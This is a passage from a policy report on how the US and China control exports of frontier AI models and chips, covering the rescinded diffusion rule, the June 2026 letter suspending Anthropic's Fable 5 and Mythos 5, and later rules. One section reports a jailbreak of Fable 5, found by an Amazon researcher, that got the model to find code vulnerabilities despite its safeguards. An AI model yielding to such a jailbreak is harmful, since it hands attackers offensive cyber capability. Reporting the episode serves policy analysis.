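| Poland | No licence needed if the site meets the security conditions | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
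| UAE | No licence needed if the site meets the security conditions | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| China | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

The rule treated Poland and the UAE identically because, for model weights, it had only one category between the closest US partners and the countries under an arms embargo. Poland is a democracy and a member of NATO and the EU, while voters in the UAE cannot remove its ruling families. Someone who feared that a government might use a frontier model to entrench itself would surely distinguish between the two.

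The company's own data centre in the UAE is also a weak point. The exception treats it like one in Japan, on the theory that an American owner with good security will keep control of the weights. American ownership and good security are a reasonable defence against a careless local partner, but they protect much less against the kind of seizure by a host government that Amodei warned about.

The answer could change even if the model and the countries stayed the same. Suppose a developer published an open-weight model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match. The threshold would rise above 3 × 10^26, and entry 4E091 would no longer cover the American company's model. The company could then send the weights even to China without a licence under this entry, although separate restrictions on military and sanctioned users would still apply.

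Customers in all four countries could still use the model over the internet, because the rule did not restrict hosted access. BIS hoped to spread the benefits of frontier models without giving up custody of the weights. An Emirati hospital and a security agency there could both have sent queries to a model in California, so the rule did little to prevent the repression that the intelligence assessment had warned of unless the security agency needed its own copy of the model.

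### Was the middle tier a fair compromise?

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way to spread American AI safely. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world and took account of allies' desire to share in the benefits, as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The White House was more openly commercial, saying that the world's AI should run "on American rails", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*.

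BIS also argued that a staged release of the newest models would give governments and developers time to learn what each generation could do and prepare safeguards before many parties held the weights. This argument doesn't depend on distrusting countries such as Switzerland or Portugal, because each additional holder adds another chance of a leak, even if every holder is honest.

Supporters could argue that the middle tier was not a permanent exclusion, and for chips this was largely true. A country that gave security assurances could double its cap, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved operators did not count against the cap. By 2027, one national operator could have had more than six times as much computing power as the basic cap allowed a whole country, and several could operate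 at once. The caps gave companies a strong reason to improve their security, and the requirements were specific enough for them to know what to do.

To be approved, a national operator in the middle tier also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States. Either government could rescind the arrangement, and the operator might then lose its approval. This gave BIS a way to respond if a trusted country changed, at least for chips, since operators need a continuing supply of new ones.

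Companies in middle-tier countries had almost no way to gain custody of frontier model weights. A Polish cloud company could have met every security requirement and gained approval for hundreds of thousands of chips, and BIS would still have presumed against letting it hold those weights. Its only clear options were to use a model hosted by someone else, run an open-weight model, or hope that Poland joined the 18 countries in the top tier. BIS may have been right that custody required more caution, but the argument that good security earned access applied mainly to the chip rules.

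Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, led the opposition. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last-minute export controls* (2025) reports that its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the proposals "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach". He also complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. Nvidia argued in its public statement that the government had until then been wise not to dictate how companies designed and sold mainstream computers.

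Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but its complaint about secrecy had some basis. BIS issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment, which export law allows, and invited comments afterwards. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reports that trade groups for chip companies and for the makers of chip-making tools also objected, writing to President Biden.

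Dangor (2025), in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*, noted at the time that countries outside the top tier were unhappy too. A later briefing by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, describes considerable pushback from American allies and the AI industry, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation. Allies outside the top tier also resented that Washington had publicly ranked them below their neighbours without explaining why, and that a company in Lisbon or Zurich could lose a contract to a competitor in Madrid or Munich because of where it was based.

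These objections count more against the list of countries than against controlling weights. BIS could have kept the licence requirement for weights while publishing its assessments, giving excluded countries a way to apply, or treating the EU as one destination. These changes would have required it to defend its judgement of each country in public, which is diplomatically awkward, but it had diplomatic trouble anyway when it left the judgements unexplained.

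### The decision not to enforce the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also adopted the allies' complaint, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

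Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The administration had rejected its predecessor's list but still separated trusted countries from untrusted ones. In the announcement, Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, but he did not name the trusted countries or explain how BIS would choose them.

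The restrictions on the bottom tier remained in force for chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule didn't affect it. Model weights, controlled under entry 4E091, had no earlier licence requirement. According to Holland & Knight's guide to the November 2026 chip rule, officials were told from May 2025 not to enforce the entry, though it stayed in the regulations until the 2026 rule deleted it.

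## Which US controls apply to frontier models now?

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has had no general licence requirement for frontier model weights. It controls the chips that train and run these models, and it can restrict a single model by writing to its developer. It used this power on Anthropic in June 2026, the first time it had enforced an export control on a model.

### The letter of 12 June

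At the start of June the administration seemed to prefer voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June created a way for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026). Anthropic was then selling Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and offering Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

Reddie recounts that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. The officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to exploit the model's hacking skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models.

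On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the published regulations do not list. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. This letter required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even one of its own employees in California. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

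Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. From conversations with officials, the company understood that the jailbreak largely involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said nobody could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall.

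Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the danger, since its main product had just come off the market. It also conceded that no developer can prevent jailbreaks entirely and that someone will probably find one that defeats most of a model's safeguards. But the government gave the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the threat justified the order.

The letter's restrictions applied equally to allies and adversaries. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but its British staff lost the right to use the model under the same rule that applied to officers of the People's Liberation Army. If the aim was to keep a dangerous tool from hostile states, the rule was very crude.

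Transformer argues instead that the government wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and chose export law because it was available. The article argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model completely, and that the result was a licensing system for new models with no tests, thresholds or statute. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This supports Transformer's explanation because it is a reason to delay a release for everyone. However, Reddie suggests that Anthropic's decision to shut the models down completely may also have served a political purpose, so the shutdown alone doesn't show what officials intended.

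### From a worldwide restriction to a list of partners

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. He wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed these partners, which were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to these organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The letter did not exempt anyone from the licence requirement for Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards.

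Under the second letter, trust depended on a person's employer. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American power company but not at a French power company. The government effectively asked American employers to vouch for their foreign staff, which is easier than assessing every country they come from.

Mondaq reports that another developer, like Anthropic, limited a release that same day. It gave its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. The informal request thus had much the same effect as an export control order.

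The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 1 July. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would gradually bring back Fable 5 and said it could release Mythos 5 to US organisations. It said it would "coordinate with the government" before giving Mythos 5 to more US and foreign partners in Glasswing, its programme for sharing its strongest cybersecurity models.

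Ordinary foreign users could use Fable 5 again, subject to its safeguards. Foreign organisations' access to Mythos 5 still depended on an understanding between Anthropic and US officials, even though the formal controls were gone. A hospital in Toronto could use Canada's place in the country groups to judge its chances of buying most other controlled goods, but not its chances of getting Mythos 5.

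### Can the government control access to a hosted model?

The June letter rested on two legal grounds, and lawyers have found problems with both. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for a jet engine. The Mayer Brown lawyers point out on Mondaq that the letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 supplied this information. The regulatory definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to frontier AI.

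The diffusion rule avoided some of this difficulty by controlling weights, which are a specific file. The June letter instead made the model itself the controlled item, which the department had never done before.

Lutnick's other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. This ground fits the facts better, because a model that can discover unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them would obviously interest such a service. But the regulation concerns named countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. The government could argue that a spy agency can use a customer in any country as a front. That would justify checking customers carefully, but it hardly justifies treating every foreign person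 as a likely front.

Both grounds also require that something be exported. Companies have read BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that using software on someone else's computer is not an export, provided the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud computing industry had relied on these opinions, and they were still on the agency's website after the June letter.

One distinction might reconcile the opinions with the letter. A company that rents out computing power supplies a general tool, whereas a model can give its user finished attack code. If that code is itself a controlled item, sending it abroad could be an export even though the model's weights stay where they are. Mondaq mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output. On that reading, however, a licence requirement should apply only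 to dangerous answers, and not to a foreign user's harmless requests, such as help with a tax return.

Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items, such as renting advanced chips through a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had campaigned for the bill, WilmerHale notes, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. By mid-November the bill had not become law. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

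Opponents of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence for this, but legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

A court could also answer the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the United States to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The government also lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which gives judges a reason to dismiss such a case without deciding who was right. Judges sometimes rule anyway when a dispute is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a trial.

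Until a court or Congress settles the issue, every company that sells a capable model has to plan for another letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to verify their users' nationality. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect passports or similar documents, greatly reducing users' privacy, to enforce a distinction that the government dropped within weeks.

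Mondaq suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, its holding category for newly controlled items, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. All developers would then know the threshold in advance, and BIS could set different licence requirements for Canada and China.

### Are model weights speech?

A licensing system for models might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

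The closest precedent, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also concerns export controls. In the 1990s the law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and the government told him he needed a licence. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. This reasoning is harder to apply to model weights. Nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the developer thinks, so a judge might see the file as a machine part. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study and build on their work.

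The free-speech question matters most for open-weight developers. Requiring a licence to post weights online would restrict publication in advance, which American courts particularly distrust. A company that sells hosted access to a foreign bank has a weaker free-speech claim, because the sale looks like ordinary commerce. The courts may not need to decide the question soon, because the June letter affected only hosted models and US export rules still exempt published weights.

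Vagle's advice makes sense even if weights turn out not to be speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide promptly and allow quick review by a judge. A frontier model may lead the field for only a few months, so an open-ended delay can harm a developer almost as much as a refusal. Anthropic had no deadline for a decision and little explanation to contest.

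### Repealing the diffusion rule

The administration returned to chip controls on 16 November 2026, when BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors. The rule took effect three days later. Its text uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

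The rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including entry 4E091, which controlled closed-weight models above a computing threshold. It also removes the provision that extended US control to models trained abroad on American chips.

BIS went back to a more selective system for chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and keeps worldwide US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The national caps and the list of 18 favoured partners are gone. BIS added tests for where a company has its headquarters and whether a country is a likely smuggling route.

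### The headquarters test

To stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy, BIS controls foreign data centres that give more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The D:5 group has 22 members, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The threshold corresponds to about 750 Nvidia H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, which is realistic for a large training run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 750 would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the diffusion rule began to control a model. They would be much more useful for running such a model. A one-terabyte model fits on 16 H100s with room for working data, so 750 could run about 45 copies at once. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low,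 since the diffusion rule let a buyer have more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

Suppose an American company operates a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s. It rents 500 to a firm in Shanghai, which amounts to about 8 million units of computing power and needs no licence. It then rents another 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a second Chinese firm. BIS adds together the computing power rented to all customers covered by the test, so the total is now about 12.7 million units and the company needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, covers only computing power that customers use exclusively for that purpose.

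BIS also adds up the computing power of separate data centres if they are linked and operate as one. This should make it difficult to train a large model on rented chips by staying below the limit at each site, since training normally requires the chips to work together closely. The rule is less of an obstacle to running a finished model, because each copy can answer queries independently. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them.

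The control also restricts access to some hosted models by regulating the chips they run on. In a passage quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS applies it to a customer from outside the D:5 group that trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. If a Japanese firm ran its model in a data centre in Osaka and sold access to Chinese businesses, the computing power behind those sales could count towards the limit. The rule requires a licence only for chips that leave the United States or that change hands or uses abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a model hosted in the United States.

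The headquarters test is easier to apply than a check on every user's nationality, and it avoids penalising individuals for their citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works for a Singaporean company may use its computers. But a company can move its headquarters more easily than a person can change citizenship. To prevent evasion, BIS tries to make a chip seller find out whether people or companies in D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control a data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not tell the seller, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use.

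In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) traces the test to November 2023, when it began to require a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. The agency now says this rule has always covered some rentals, including cases where such a company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

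National Law Review ridicules this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. The old rule did restrict chips "for an entity" based in China, and that phrase can be read in the broader sense. But companies had relied on the agency's earlier opinions when they built data centres, so they have little reason to trust its next assurance.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true only of the very best chips. Since January 2026 the government has considered licences to sell Nvidia's H200, which has as much processing power as the H100 and more memory, to approved customers in China. The buyer must screen its own customers,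 and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy H200s for use at home, while a company in Malaysia that rents chips to it must apply for permission to provide the same model.

### Five risky countries and one upgraded partner

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. The rule's summary gives only the risk of diversion as a reason, and there is some public evidence of that risk for the Asian countries. According to National Law Review, they became leading importers of advanced AI chips soon after the United States tightened its controls on China, although their economies are comparatively small. This pattern could reflect smuggling, but it could also reflect the rental business that companies believed was legal.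 Brazil was not part of the pattern, so the reason for including it is less obvious.

US-owned buyers are exempt from the licence requirement if their supplier reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. The exemption makes sense if American owners are less likely to let chips be diverted, but it also gives them a considerable commercial advantage.

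A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or lower those countries' status in the export control system. These warnings give governments a reason to act. The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

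The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 10 July that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would move to country group A:5, which includes Canada and Japan, and leave groups D:3 and D:4 (*News and Updates*, 2026). The UAE's government and certain approved companies could also receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its support for the American operation Epic Fury, and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American data centres and other AI infrastructure.

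Despite the upgrade, UAE buyers outside the approved list still need a licence for chips, according to Holland & Knight. The country's removal from group D:4 would otherwise have ended that requirement. BIS evidently trusts particular Emirati organisations more than it trusts the country as a whole. This approach is more precise than rating a whole country, although the approved list includes the government itself.

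The two decisions are consistent if the only concern is whether chips will reach China, but they make little sense as a judgement about how countries govern themselves. A Brazilian company needs a licence for chips that the Emirati state can import freely, even though Brazilians, unlike Emiratis, can vote out their government.

The country groups can also have effects that nobody seems to have intended. Under another part of the November rule, chip designers can have their chips made more easily if they are based in group A:1, group A:5 or Taiwan. An Emirati designer would now meet this location requirement, but Israeli designers do not, and they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

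### What remains of the control on weights

The table shows the general US rules in early December 2026. BIS can add to them at any time by letter.

| What the foreign recipient would get | General rule |
|---|---|
| Published weights | No licence needed |
| Unpublished weights | No licence requirement specific to weights; restrictions on sanctioned recipients and military intelligence services still apply |
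| Hosted access to a model that runs in the United States | No general licence requirement |
| Computing power in a foreign data centre | Licence needed if companies based in D:5 countries or Macau receive more than 12 million units |
| Advanced chips | Licence needed for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau, the five diversion-risk countries and the UAE, with exceptions; also for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau wherever they operate |

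Under the diffusion rule, a developer would have needed licences to store a large closed-weight model with local companies in Poland, the UAE or China, but not in Japan. Today it appears to need no licence specifically for the weights in any of these countries, including China, as long as the recipient is not under sanctions or tied to military intelligence. On paper, an American company can send a frontier model to an ordinary Chinese firm more easily than it can send the chips to run it.

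Closed-weight developers are unlikely to try this, because they would be giving their most valuable asset to a competitor. If one tried, the government could forbid the transfer by letter, but only if officials heard about it in time.

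## How do China and the AI companies decide who may receive a model?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on frontier models. The proposal names no banned countries, and officials would decide on recipients one licence at a time. The big American developers instead publish lists of the countries they serve and turn away everyone else, often when no law requires it.

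### China's three tests for a restricted model

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies cannot export, and restricted ones, which they can export only with a licence. A proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit 6 of the 23 AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

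According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited group includes software that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection. It also includes high-performance AI agents for defence or core government systems, and models that provide services and were trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law.

Most frontier models would fall under the restricted group, if they fell under either. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology, such as its weights, source code and key checkpoints (copies saved during training), if the model met any one of these tests:

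- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks in the global top 10 for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how the tests differ. It doesn't meet the first test's threshold of 10^26 operations, which is also the number in the American diffusion rule. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that no released Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that number of operations.

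Kimi K3 is one of only four Chinese models that meet the size test, by ChinaTalk's count. Chinese developers are short of chips, so many build large models that use only a small part of the network for each piece of data. Another of the four is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion weights in total and 95 billion active at a time. At six operations per active weight, training it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion pieces of data, compared with about 7 trillion if the whole network worked on every piece. A test based on computation alone would therefore miss China's biggest models, but a developer could avoid the size test by stopping just short of 2 trillion weights.

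The ranking test is much vaguer. The ministries would rely on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers, but they don't name any, and testers often disagree. A model could qualify through its overall performance, how often people use it, its training efficiency or its safety, so a small but popular model might need a licence. The safety criterion could also make an unusually safe model harder to export than a less safe one.

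A model that fails all three tests could still need a licence because of its training data. The ministries would restrict models that are trained on "important data" and then used to provide services. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the restriction could apply even if the data never left China. Developers could avoid it if the important data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of their training data and they met several other conditions.

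### Publishing and hosting

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and the ministries would exempt technology that is already public. Anyone could keep sharing the Kimi K3 weights, although Moonshot would need a licence to export its unpublished training code. The exemption would not cover the release of the next Kimi model. National Law Review (2026) points out that a first release is not "already public", so a developer would need permission to publish a new restricted model.

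The Ministry of Commerce says this permission would be automatic. In answers to reporters, reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson promises that developers could export almost as soon as they filed. The ministry would still gain a checkpoint that American officials lack, because a US developer can take weights outside export law by posting them. Beijing could stop a release by making the licence less automatic. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, and Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports uncertainty among Indian businesses that rely on such releases.

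For unpublished models, the ministry treats hosted access separately from possession of the weights, much as the diffusion rule did. The table shows the proposed treatment of a restricted model.

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | No licence |
| Puts a "lightweight" version on foreign users' devices | No licence, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
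| Moves the weights to its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, automatic |

The exemption for hosted access in the first row does not cover a developer that has to move the weights abroad to provide the service. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud. Its current models have fewer than 2 trillion weights, but ChinaTalk expects its next ones to have more. If Z.ai then gave Amazon unpublished weights, it would need an ordinary licence, even if customers could only send queries. The ministry also offers the exemption only for restricted models, not for prohibited ones such as those trained on core data.

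### Who would decide about recipients?

The Ministry of Commerce says the proposal is not aimed at any country, region or entity, but officials could still approve one buyer and refuse another. National Law Review explains that existing Chinese regulations require a company exporting restricted technology to get a letter of intent before serious negotiations begin, and then an export licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a Georgetown University translation of the previous version, notes that the catalogue doesn't describe how officials review these applications. Other laws and regulations cover that process.

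The catalogue names no country, but a revision to it can affect a particular one. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. According to The Straits Times, Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave the Chinese government a say over any sale.

The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The exports must serve purposes such as technology sharing or training, and the ministry has not explained what the extra support would be. Membership could become China's version of a trusted list, though a country would get on it by joining a Chinese initiative.

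None of the official reasons depends on how a recipient state treats its citizens. The ministry worries that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could turn AI against critical infrastructure or government systems. According to ChinaTalk, many of the entries are also meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade, told the state-run Global Times that the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's best technologies.

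Without a country list, Beijing avoids the disputes that Washington had with Portugal and Switzerland. But foreign governments have no published standard to meet, and Chinese officials can trade access for political favours. The US letters to Anthropic in June 2026 had some of the same faults.

### The duty to register

The licence requirements are only a proposal, but a duty to register took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let it pass to a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. Companies must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. They must also register exports that had already begun.

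Registration requires a filing but not approval, according to National Law Review. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision with such a system and thinks officials are collecting data to help them decide what to license.

In December 2025 the US company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that a similar change of owner would in future trigger the need for an export licence, and that a company could not avoid this by moving its headquarters.

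According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. State media have an interest in making the system look easy, but the report suggests that developers now register before they publish weights.

Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version since. A 3 December post by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still describes a consultation draft, although the firm may have written it earlier. The previous revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final catalogue in July.

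### Company lists and ownership rules

A company that sells hosted access to a model decides who may receive it each time someone opens an account. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and both have left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block API traffic from unsupported places. Sanctions largely required it to exclude Iran and North Korea, but no general US rule stopped it from serving ordinary Chinese businesses. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use them through data centres outside China, so some Chinese companies could get models from Microsoft that OpenAI would not provide directly.

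A Chinese company can easily get around a list based on location by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic responded in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which announced that it would refuse companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

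Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary may be unable to refuse. It also feared that such companies would use its models to support hostile militaries or train rival models by distillation. The concern about rival models is partly commercial, though an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

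The 50% threshold is easier to apply to a single owner than to a chain of owners. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. The Shanghai company can outvote the other owners at each step, but its share of the Singapore firm is only 36%. Anthropic's broader wording about control should cover this firm, if Anthropic can find out who owns it.

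For the most sensitive models, companies have begun to vet individual customers. Anthropic does this through its Glasswing programme, and in February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on security professionals who verify their identity. Vetting can exclude a criminal in Ohio, whom a country list would let through. But vetting takes time and favours large organisations the company already knows. A hospital in Nairobi may need to fix its software as urgently as an American bank but find it harder to get an invitation.

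### Nationality, location or ownership?

Governments and companies have used all three tests. The June order against Anthropic depended on nationality, and the supported lists depend mainly on location. Anthropic's 2025 rule depends on ownership, as does much of the American control on rented chips. The table applies each test to four imaginary users, assuming that China is the only excluded country.

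| User | Nationality test | Location test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student in Toronto | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| German carmaker's office in Shanghai | Depends on the employee | Refused | Accepted |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Depends on the employee | Accepted | Refused |
| Singapore front company for the Chinese military, with a local owner on paper | Accepted if a local opens the account | Accepted | Accepted |

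A nationality test is the harshest on individuals, since it treats a student as an agent of a government she may have left her country to escape. It is also the hardest to run, as Anthropic found in June. OpenAI collects some of the information such a test needs. In 2025 it began asking organisations that wanted certain advanced models to verify themselves with an identity document from a supported country.

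A user's location is the easiest thing to check because every internet connection shows roughly where it comes from, but a virtual private network can disguise it. Resellers are a bigger problem. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers.

Of the three tests, ownership comes closest to the danger Anthropic describes, because a parent company can give its subsidiary orders. But it misses influence exerted without shares, such as pressure on an employee's family, and ownership records can be false or secret. The front company in the last row passes all three tests, although it is the user it is most important to stop. Only an investigation of the customer and its behaviour would be likely to find it.

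### Are private companies making foreign policy?

When a company refuses a whole country, it makes a decision that people usually expect governments to make, and the people affected cannot vote the company out or appeal to a court. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has supported Hong Kong, so a bank there can only look for another supplier.

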